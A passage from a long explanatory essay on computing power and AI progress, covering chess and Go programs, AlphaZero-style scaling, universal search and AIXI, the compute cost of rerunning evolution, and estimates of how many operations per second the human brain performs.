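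The percentages in the table are easy to misread because chess programs gained faster computers and better ideas in the same decades. A line fitted to computing power alone therefore also picks up gains that came from the ideas. Thompson and colleagues treated the remaining 12 per cent in chess as the effect of other causes, such as better algorithms. But they also cited a test which found that a modern chess program on one ordinary 1994 processor would have played at Kasparov's level. Such a program would have needed only a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's speed, so better software must have contributed far more than the 12 per cent figure implies.

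They defended their causal language by pointing to engineers' experiments. Weather forecasters, for instance, can run a model for two hours instead of one and see whether the forecast improves. Ken Thompson's matches were also experiments of this kind. Such experiments show that more computing power improves performance, but not how much it contributed to forty years of progress.

Whether growth is linear also depends on the scale. Elo is logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The 242 points gained from ten times the computing power multiply the odds of winning by about four, and the next factor of ten multiplies them by about four again. As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains for similar curves, a straight line in Elo is a power law in playing strength. Whether this growth seems slow therefore depends on whether it is measured in rating points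 or in odds of winning.

### Why Go was harder

In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. A typical position offers about 250 possible moves, and a game lasts about 150 moves. *Alpha Beta* quotes John McCarthy's remark that chess programs relied on the limited branching of the chess tree and that the ideas behind them were inadequate for Go.

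Go's branching factor only partly explains its difficulty. With perfect pruning, each further half-move in Go multiplies the work by about 16, so a computer that doubles in speed every 18 months can search one half-move deeper every six years, compared with every four years in chess. A Go machine as fast as Deep Blue could have looked eight half-moves ahead. Belle played master-level chess at that depth, but some Go fights run across the whole board and take far more than eight half-moves to resolve.

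The greater obstacle in Go was evaluating positions. A chess program can roughly estimate who is winning by counting pieces. Go stones are all alike, and whether a group is strong or doomed may depend on what happens many moves later. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist found successful rules of thumb for judging positions, so programs had to learn them. Without better evaluation, a faster computer would have searched more positions but misjudged those too.

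Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers adopted in 2006, offered a way around the problem. To evaluate a position, the program plays many quick games from it to the end, choosing moves partly at random, and averages the results. Because the rules determine who won each game, the program needs no formula for judging unfinished ones. The method is still brute force, but it makes better use of the computer by recording the results and spending more of the later games on promising moves. A program soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a 9-by-9 board, and by the mid-2010s the best programs played at the level of strong amateurs on the full-size board.

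### AlphaGo and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks to this search. Its policy network learned to predict the moves of good human players from 30 million positions, and a copy then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Its value network learned to predict the winner by training on another 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. The search used the policy network to pick plausible moves and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions.

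At each step down the tree, AlphaGo picks the move with the highest sum of Q and a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N). Q is the average result of that move so far, P is the probability the policy network gives it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The bonus steers the search toward moves with a high P, and it shrinks as a move is tried more often. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game played from there to the end. After many repetitions, it plays the move it has tried most often.

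In AlphaGo, learning replaced a surprising amount of search. Silver and colleagues found that a single evaluation of a position by the value network was almost as accurate as playing many games to the end with the strong policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. With no search at all, that policy network won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games per move. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1, nineteen years after Hut had suggested that such a win might take a hundred.

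AlphaGo searched fewer positions than Deep Blue but used more computing power, because running its networks took several orders of magnitude more computation per position than an ordinary evaluation formula. Neil Thompson and his colleagues roughly estimated that AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. AlphaGo therefore needed both the new method and the new hardware, and the match can't show how much either would have achieved alone.

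Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. It started with random moves, used search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone, and then trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner. The improved network made the next search stronger. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that after three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. It used 4 of Google's specialised AI chips (TPUs), while the earlier version used 48. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,185. Without search, its network rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete system that had beaten Fan. Training had given the network most of the strength that the earlier program gained from search, but search still added more than 2,000 points.

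AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, or Japanese chess, as well as Go. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), it played 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, winning 28 and drawing the rest. It examined 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, whereas people had spent years refining Stockfish's evaluation formula.

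Much of the computing had moved from the match to the training. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate practice games, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. Those 20,000 chip-hours would have been enough to choose 300,000 moves at the match's rate of four TPUs for one minute per move. Practice on this scale was possible because a computer can play chess games very quickly and the rules specify exactly which moves are legal and who has won. Problems outside games rarely have such exact rules.

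### Exchanging training for search

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how far training can replace search. Jones used Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because the board's size is easy to change. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, saved 2,800 versions at different stages of training, and had them play one another.

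Between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points on every board size. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to Jones that the same thing happens if each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. Perhaps more compute gives a program more chances to find a good strategy, though Jones thought the match might be a coincidence. He found no sudden jumps in performance that would suggest the program had grasped some key idea. Later researchers found similar compute scaling in Connect Four and Pentago.

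On the 9-by-9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let the program play equally well with about 15 times less search compute. For example, a program that examined 150 positions per move could train ten times as much and examine only ten. Whether this saves compute overall depends on how much people use the program, because it trains only once but searches at every move. If the original training took as much compute as the search for a million moves, the extra training would take as much as the search for another nine million, and would reduce the search compute for each move by 14/15. The savings would equal the extra training compute after about 9.6 million moves.

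Jones varied the search only from 1 to 512 positions per move, on a small board where his best programs already played almost perfectly. His exchange rate between training and search may not hold for harder problems, but developers of language models face the same choice between using more compute for training and using more on each question.

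## Searching for intelligence itself: universal algorithms and simulated evolution

AlphaZero learned to play three games from their rules alone, but people had designed its network and its search. The boldest version of the argument from computing power needs no designers. If a computer can produce strong AI, some program does it, and a computer that tried every program would eventually find that one. People would only need to recognise intelligence, not understand it. The argument's second premise, that some finite amount of compute R is enough, would then hold, but R might be very large.

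### Running every program

In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described a universal search method for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all possible programs side by side, because some never stop and would block the rest if the programs ran one after another. Each program's share of the time halves with every extra bit (a single 0 or 1) in its length, so a program of l bits gets a share of 2^(−l). To keep the shares from adding up to more than one, the programming language must not allow any complete program to be the beginning of another.

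If some program of l bits produces a correct answer in t steps, Levin's search finds a correct answer within roughly 2^l × t steps. For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, this is about a billion steps. The factor 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so Levin's search is only a fixed number of times slower than the best program, even if nobody has thought of that program. But the fixed number is enormous for programs of any useful length.

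The search also needs a way to test whether a program is intelligent. A computer can check proposed factors of a number by multiplying them, but there is no comparably simple test for general intelligence. Somebody would have to write a test, and if it had gaps, the search would probably find a short program that passed without being intelligent long before it found an intelligent one.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

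Ray Solomonoff had already used similar weights for prediction in 1964. Suppose a computer has seen the digits 01010101 and must guess the next one. Solomonoff induction considers every program whose output begins with those digits, gives each a weight of 2^(−l), and adds up the weights of the programs that predict each possible next digit. A program that prints "01" forever is shorter than one that prints it four times and then switches to ones, so 0 is judged more likely. If the next digit turns out to be 1, the first program is excluded because its output no longer matches.

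Marcus Hutter's AIXI adds planning to this kind of prediction. It is an agent that repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It treats every program that could be generating its observations and rewards as a hypothesis about the world, weighted as Solomonoff proposed. It then finds the plan with the highest average total reward across these hypotheses, takes the plan's first action, and plans again with the new observation and reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher average reward across all computable environments, weighted in the same way, although AIXI doesn't do best in every environment.

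No computer can run AIXI. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves this by contradiction. If AIXI were computable, somebody could build an environment that ran a copy of it and gave the full reward forever to any agent that chose differently from the copy. An optimal agent would learn to choose differently, but AIXI can't, because it always makes the same choices as its copy.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter therefore settled for a computable version that is at least as intelligent as any program within set limits. This version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits and allows each of them t steps per cycle of one action and the response to it. Every program outputs an action and an estimate of the resulting reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. Because this rule would favor programs that greatly overestimate their reward, AIXItl first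 searches all proofs up to a chosen length and admits only programs that provably never overestimate. According to *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, this preparation takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proofs, and each cycle afterwards takes time of order t × 2^l. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* states that in chess such a system would be superior to any brute-force minimax program within the limits, provided it could take 2^l times as long over each move.

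Suppose, very generously, that each program needs only one operation per cycle. The 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 would then be enough for a single cycle with programs of up to 88 bits, or eleven characters of text. Each further bit doubles the compute required. If compute kept growing fivefold a year, the limit would rise by 2.3 bits a year and reach 1,000 bits, or about two lines of text, in almost four centuries. Given a suitable reward, unlimited compute might well be enough without insight into intelligence, but this R is of no use to a forecaster.

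Genewein and colleagues agree that brute-force versions of AIXI are mainly of theoretical interest, since linear gains in intelligence would require compute to grow very rapidly. They see language models as a more practical descendant. Training a large network to predict internet text can be viewed as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, to which developers then add planning. They think this gives some support to the idea that current methods can achieve a lot, but they say the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive.

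### The cost of rerunning evolution

Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, and it can't have done so by trying every possibility. The computer scientist Eric Baum very roughly estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If each had tested a different program, they would have covered at most the programs up to about 130 bits long, while a human genome holds about six billion bits. Natural selection got further because it keeps what works and varies it slightly. Programmers imitate this with genetic algorithms, which test a population of candidate programs, copy the best ones with random changes, and repeat.

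Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found two arguments in the writings of Moravec and others who appeal to evolution. The first, which Moravec made in 1976, is that engineers can't find it extremely hard to produce intelligence if blind evolution produced it. The second is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's work with genetic algorithms. The second argument depends on how much computing power this would take, which Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate.

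They assumed that engineers can skip everything before nervous systems, which appeared less than a billion years ago. To test a candidate, a genetic algorithm would have to simulate its brain as it develops and learns, so they counted neurons instead of animals. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Giving each one a fruit fly's 10⁵ neurons, which is on the high side, makes 10²⁴, and another factor of ten covers all other animals. (Early humans hardly matter, since fewer than 10⁷ people had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.) Multiplying 10²⁵ neurons by a billion years covers every generation without counting generations. To finish in one year, the computer must run the simulation a billion times faster than real time.

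The remaining input is the computing power needed to simulate a neuron, which depends on how much detail the simulation needs. Each total in the last column is the speed multiplied by the 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year run, FLOP/s | Total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated together | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁴² |
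| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10³⁷ | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10⁴⁰ | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Many separate compartments per neuron | 1.2 to 12 billion | 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ | 4 × 10⁵⁰ to 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, although the inputs they list put the lower end at 10³⁴. These figures are speeds, whereas the table lists totals. The fastest supercomputer at the time managed 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and ordinary computers took 6.7 years to become ten times faster, so they concluded that even another century of Moore's law wouldn't close the gap. Training compute has grown much faster than that. If it grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach the smallest total in the table in 21 years and the largest in 36, provided that spending can keep rising for that long.

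An engineer could probably produce intelligence with far less computation than evolution used. Natural selection often worked against intelligence, because big brains use energy and take time to mature. Much of evolution involved other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom thought avoiding this waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and knew of no good way to decide which. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off the smallest total leaves 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, which one of the V100 chips that trained ImageGPT could do in about four minutes at its peak speed. With a range this wide, the estimate can't predict when strong AI will arrive. It is more useful as a rough upper limit on the computation needed, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra later used evolution that way in her compute-based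 forecast.

The estimate is incomplete even as an upper bound, because it counts only nervous systems. Animals also need bodies and a world to live in, which a simulation would have to supply. Simulating a world down to its particles would be hopeless. Putting the candidates into robots would avoid that, but robots operate in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom replied that a simple artificial world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature, and that testing a creature may take far fewer operations than simulating its whole life. AlphaZero is an encouraging example, since its world was a board and a few rules. But nobody knows how simple a world can be and still produce general intelligence. If simulating the world took a million times as much computation as simulating the brains, computing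 power would reach the required level more than eight years later, even if it grew fivefold a year.

### Luck and selection effects

Both evolutionary arguments assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence arose almost everywhere. So it seems we can't infer the odds from our own existence. If the odds were that low, simulating a single Earth would almost certainly fail, and the totals in the table would be far too small.

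Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Under the self-indication assumption, one should favour hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely would then consider easy intelligence 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable, and hardly any biological evidence could change that. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to settling a question about biology in this way. Under the self-sampling assumption, one should reason as if one were a random member of some class of observers. All evolved observers find that they evolved, so on this view that fact is not evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, and one has to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort.

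Convergent evolution, as in Moravec's octopuses and crows, provides some evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. Observers must find intelligence among their own ancestors, but nothing guarantees that they will find it in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and both lineages went on to develop memory and tool use. Coombs and Trestman (2025), in *Multi-trait convergent trends in the evolution of brains and cognition*, argue that vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses, evolved complex brains independently. This makes it unlikely that the path from the first nervous systems to a crow's brain needed much luck.

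This evidence doesn't cover the first or last steps of that path. All these animals inherited neurons from a shared ancestor, so the evolution of neurons might have been a fluke. Only the human line has reached human-level intelligence, though the first species to do so may prevent others from following, which weakens this as evidence that the last steps are improbable. An octopus's brain may also work in a way that can't be extended much further, like a chess program that plays superbly but can do nothing else.

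The timing of human evolution gives a little evidence about its last stretch. Suppose intelligence required n successive steps, each so improbable that it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing them all within a time t is then proportional to tⁿ, so successes tend to come late. Humans appeared after roughly four fifths of the Earth's habitable period. With seven such steps, only about 21 per cent of successful planets (0.8⁷) would have produced intelligence that early, and with hundreds of steps almost none would. The same model implies that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But it limits only the number of hard steps and not their difficulty, since a single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would leave the same record as a moderately unlikely one.

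Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument without refuting it. They were more doubtful about the hardware needed to repeat evolution. Without that hardware, the argument depends on engineers finding a shorter way, which is also the third premise of the argument from computing power.

### Whether learning from people is intractable

One shorter way is to copy the result by having a machine learn from examples of what people do, as language models largely learn from what people write. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that this can't work in practice, however good the method. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and so that a suitable program exists, but argue that no one could find it in a realistic time.

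They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She must find a program, no longer than some limit, that chooses a humanlike response slightly more often than chance. Her search is allowed to fail some of the time. The problem is intractable if no method can solve it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the number of bits needed to describe a situation. For n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2ⁿ needs about 10³⁰.

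The proof uses a puzzle that an earlier theorem had shown to be intractable. A player receives examples of questions with yes-or-no answers and is promised that either a short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The player has to find out which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method, the player could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A score clearly above chance would mean that the perfect program exists, and a score at chance level would mean that it doesn't. The player could then solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts the earlier theorem, so the fast method can't exist.

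Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems humanlike only until somebody tests it rigorously. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy argues that the proof does not show this. The examples in the puzzle can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently, including deliberately scrambled ones like the output of a code. A method that learned human behaviour would not have to learn the scrambled ones. The proof therefore shows that no method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists had known for decades. It leaves open whether human behaviour is one of the learnable patterns.

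Guerzhoy's best argument is that the same proof would work with "image recognition" in place of human behaviour. It would then show that no program can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although programs did that in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Real photographs have a great deal of structure, and convolutional networks are built in a way that suits it. Repairing the proof would require an exact mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that no such built-in advantage could make it learnable. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable.

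This seems right, so the theorem has little bearing on forecasts. A strong AI also needn't behave like a person, just as AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games to learn Go.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) later returned to evolution. If no physical process can produce human-level language in a feasible amount of computation, then either the Earth, which is a physical system, did something exponentially unlikely, or the widely held belief among computer scientists that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution is wrong. A sceptic who keeps that belief has to appeal to the kind of luck that Shulman and Bostrom described, and the octopuses and crows suggest that little of it was needed once nervous systems existed.

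## How much computing the human brain does

Repeating evolution's work would take far more computing than anyone has, but imitating a human brain might take much less. If researchers knew how many operations per second would reproduce a human brain's abilities, they would know how fast a computer has to be to run a human-level AI, assuming somebody had the program. In *Brain performance in FLOPS*, AI Impacts, a group that researches AI forecasting, reviews estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ operations per second and finds some of them hard to believe.

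### Scaling up the retina

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, based his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina has about 100 million neurons, but only a million fibres carry its results to the rest of the brain. Each fibre reports differences in brightness, over space or time, in one small patch of the image. Vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in this way, so a million detections would take 100 million instructions. The retina seems to process about ten images per second, so matching it would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. Moravec took the whole brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina and concluded that matching it would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Grace (2015), of AI Impacts,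 converted this to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s using the usual ratio between the two measures in real computers.

The result depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the whole brain. Moravec scaled by volume. The brain has only about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons would give 10¹² instructions per second, a hundredth of his figure. His figure works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. Moravec admitted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that would reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together.

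Critics can also object that the retina is unlike the rest of the brain, because signals pass through it almost entirely in one direction and it does a fairly simple job. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that this made Moravec's figure more likely to be too high than too low. He reasoned that evolution has probably optimised a basic task like edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought, so the cortex, the brain's outer layer, should contain more waste. The inventor Ray Kurzweil based his estimates on other parts of the brain. He got 10¹⁴ calculations per second by scaling up a model of how the brain locates sounds, and 10¹⁵ from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, which helps to control movement.

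These figures agree fairly well, but they all assume that the model does everything the tissue does. Simple models of the retina come close. In one comparison, a simple formula's predictions had an 80 per cent correlation with a cell's real firing, while the cell's responses to repeated showings of the same film had an 85 to 90 per cent correlation with each other. Some researchers have predicted the firing with neural networks that need at least 10 million FLOP/s per cell, whereas Moravec allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each output fibre.

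### Counting signals between neurons

Most estimates start from the connections between neurons. A neuron sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along its fibre and passes them to other neurons at points called synapses. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average number of spikes that reach each one per second, and by the number of operations needed to reproduce the effect of a spike, gives a total for the brain in operations per second.

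Bostrom assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. He thought the true value could hardly be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to stand out from the noise. In 1999 Kurzweil used 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second at each connection, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ per second. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he settled on 10¹⁶ and gave 10¹⁹ as an upper limit.

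The most thorough review of such estimates is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which Joe Carlsmith wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He thought the older estimates assumed far too many spikes. Lennie (2003) had calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and that 13 per second would use more than the whole body does. Carlsmith therefore assumed between 0.1 and 1 spike per second. At one spike per second, Bostrom's total falls to 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and Kurzweil's 1999 total to 10¹⁴.

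A program might need only one operation per spike. A spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can imitate this by adding one number to another. But the effect of a spike builds up and fades over several milliseconds, and the researcher Sarpeshkar allowed 40 operations for this. Carlsmith used 100 as his higher figure to leave room for other complications.

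| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per synapse per second | Operations per spike | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Kurzweil, 2005, upper limit | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 1,000 | about 10¹⁹ |
| Carlsmith, low | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 | 1 | 10¹³ |
| Carlsmith, high | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁷ |

A program that simulates a neuron must also calculate when it fires, and may have to check this a thousand times per second whether or not any spikes arrive. The simplest standard models take 5 to 13 operations per check, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which describes the flow of charged atoms through the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Both estimates fall roughly within Carlsmith's range. But as he points out, such estimates aren't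 independent, so they are all poor guides if counting spikes is the wrong approach.

### How the total grows with detail

Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, studied a more demanding project in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). An emulation is a software copy of a particular brain that behaves as the original would. Nobody knows how much detail such a copy needs, so they estimated the computing power required for each level of detail.

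| What the program tracks | Number of items | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections | 1 | 100 | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁵ connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10¹⁵ compartments | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²² |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ |
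| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10¹⁹ | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁰ | 1,000 | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| Locations of protein complexes | 10²¹ | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ |

(The inputs for individual neurons actually multiply to 10¹⁹, an inconsistency that Carlsmith noticed.)

The total grows by 28 orders of magnitude from the top of the table to the bottom. Twelve of these come from tracking more items, three from doing more work per update, and thirteen from updating more often. Grace calculated that, at 2015 prices, simulating a brain would have cost about $3 per hour by Moravec's estimate and about $1 trillion at the level of small molecules.

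Anyone can make a simulation more detailed, so large numbers like these don't show that a brain needs that much computing. The relevant number is the computing required by the least detailed simulation that still works. For example, a program can reproduce what a pocket calculator does without simulating the electrons in its chip. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus was that the right level of detail lay somewhere between individual neurons and small molecules, which corresponds to between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. However, people who attend such workshops aren't a representative sample of neuroscientists. They were also considering how to copy a brain, while an AI only has to do the same tasks equally well.

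### Carlsmith's conclusions

Carlsmith asked only how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. Besides counting spikes, he considered scaling up from a part of the brain, as Moravec had done, but he gave this less weight because researchers know so little about what most parts do. Physics also suggests an upper limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy, and at body temperature the brain's 20 watts is enough for about 10²² erasures per second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the brain can't perform more than about 10²² of them per second. Carlsmith didn't consider the argument conclusive, but he thought the limit was probably right.

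Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task requires more than 10²¹. He stressed that neuroscientists have no consensus and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures.

His estimate is of how much computing power would be enough, not of the minimum needed. He compared the problem to planning a bridge after seeing only one. Counting the bricks in that bridge shows how many are enough, but a better design might use far fewer. The estimate also doesn't show that anyone can write the program. And because he assumed that the machine would always have enough memory and could move data quickly enough, a particular computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s might not be able to run it.

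Some people object to estimating the brain's computing power in FLOP/s because neurons don't do arithmetic. They have no common clock, and their signals are continuous and noisy. Carlsmith answered that his method doesn't require the brain to perform floating-point operations. A steel bridge contains no bricks, but an engineer can still estimate how many bricks it would take to build one that does the same job. This is a good answer as long as computers can do the brain's tasks, which Carlsmith assumed without argument. It also means that no single number of FLOP/s is "equivalent" to a brain, although many forecasts have treated the estimates as if one were.

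### What happens inside a neuron

Estimates that count one operation per spike treat a neuron as a point that adds up its inputs. Most of a neuron's inputs arrive on its branches, called dendrites, where inputs that arrive close together can strengthen or weaken each other. Dendrites also produce their own spikes. In one set of recordings in living animals, these were five to ten times as frequent as spikes in the cell body. If each branch does its own calculation, the estimates could be much too low.

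In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, what a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron would do. They needed a network with seven layers. Carlsmith calculated that it used about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which scales to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain. When they removed the effect of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a small network with a single hidden layer was enough.

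Carlsmith regarded this as interesting but weak evidence. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network could do the same job, and they had aimed to make predictions with extreme precision, which the brain may not depend on. Predicting what something does can also take far more computing than the thing itself could perform. For example, forecasting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but nobody could use the hurricane to run the supercomputer's other computations.

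Dario Amodei, who advised Open Philanthropy and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, suggested a more general reply. Dendrites form a tree, so the number of places where branches combine their inputs can't exceed the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one operation each, then uses 10 more to compute its response, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs are instead divided among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own 10-operation calculation. The cell body then combines the ten results in the same way, which brings the total to only 1,120. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total would rise only about elevenfold.

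But this reply works best for a program that updates every synapse at every time step. Carlsmith's lower estimates save computing by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. At one spike per second, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives about one spike per millisecond. If the program also had to recalculate a hundred branches every millisecond, the computing required could rise a hundredfold or more. He considered dendrites probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computing is needed to determine when a neuron fires.

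### Moving the data

A machine with enough FLOP/s may still be too slow if its memory can't keep up. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a network of individual neurons would have to store 8 bytes for each of 10¹⁵ connections, or 8,000 terabytes. In 1998 Bostrom expected speed to be a bigger problem than memory. His reasons were that computers usually had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, and that he thought a synapse used its byte 100 times per second. If a synapse receives only one spike per second, speed is no longer the bigger problem.

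AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* directly estimates the brain's communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how quickly a computer can follow the links in a large network. In the brain the links are synapses, and each spike that crosses one counts as a traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses and neurons firing 0.1 to 2 times per second, the brain performs between 1.8 × 10¹³ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. The fastest computer by TEPS in 2014, Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reached 2.3 × 10¹³. If communication is the main bottleneck, the best hardware of 2014 was at most about thirty times slower than the brain.

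AI Impacts also converted its result into FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers achieved about 1.9 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, which would put the brain between 9 × 10¹⁵ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. AI Impacts presented the communication measure as a fairly independent check on estimates based on computation, but it uses the same numbers of synapses and spikes as those estimates. The conversion also allows about 500 operations per spike, a figure that reflects how engineers balanced communication and computation in the eight supercomputers rather than anything about neurons.

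### Brain simulations on supercomputers

Simulations of very large networks of neurons provide some evidence about what hardware alone can achieve. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, about as many as in a human brain, on a cluster with 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. He couldn't store all the connections, so his program regenerated them whenever it needed them.

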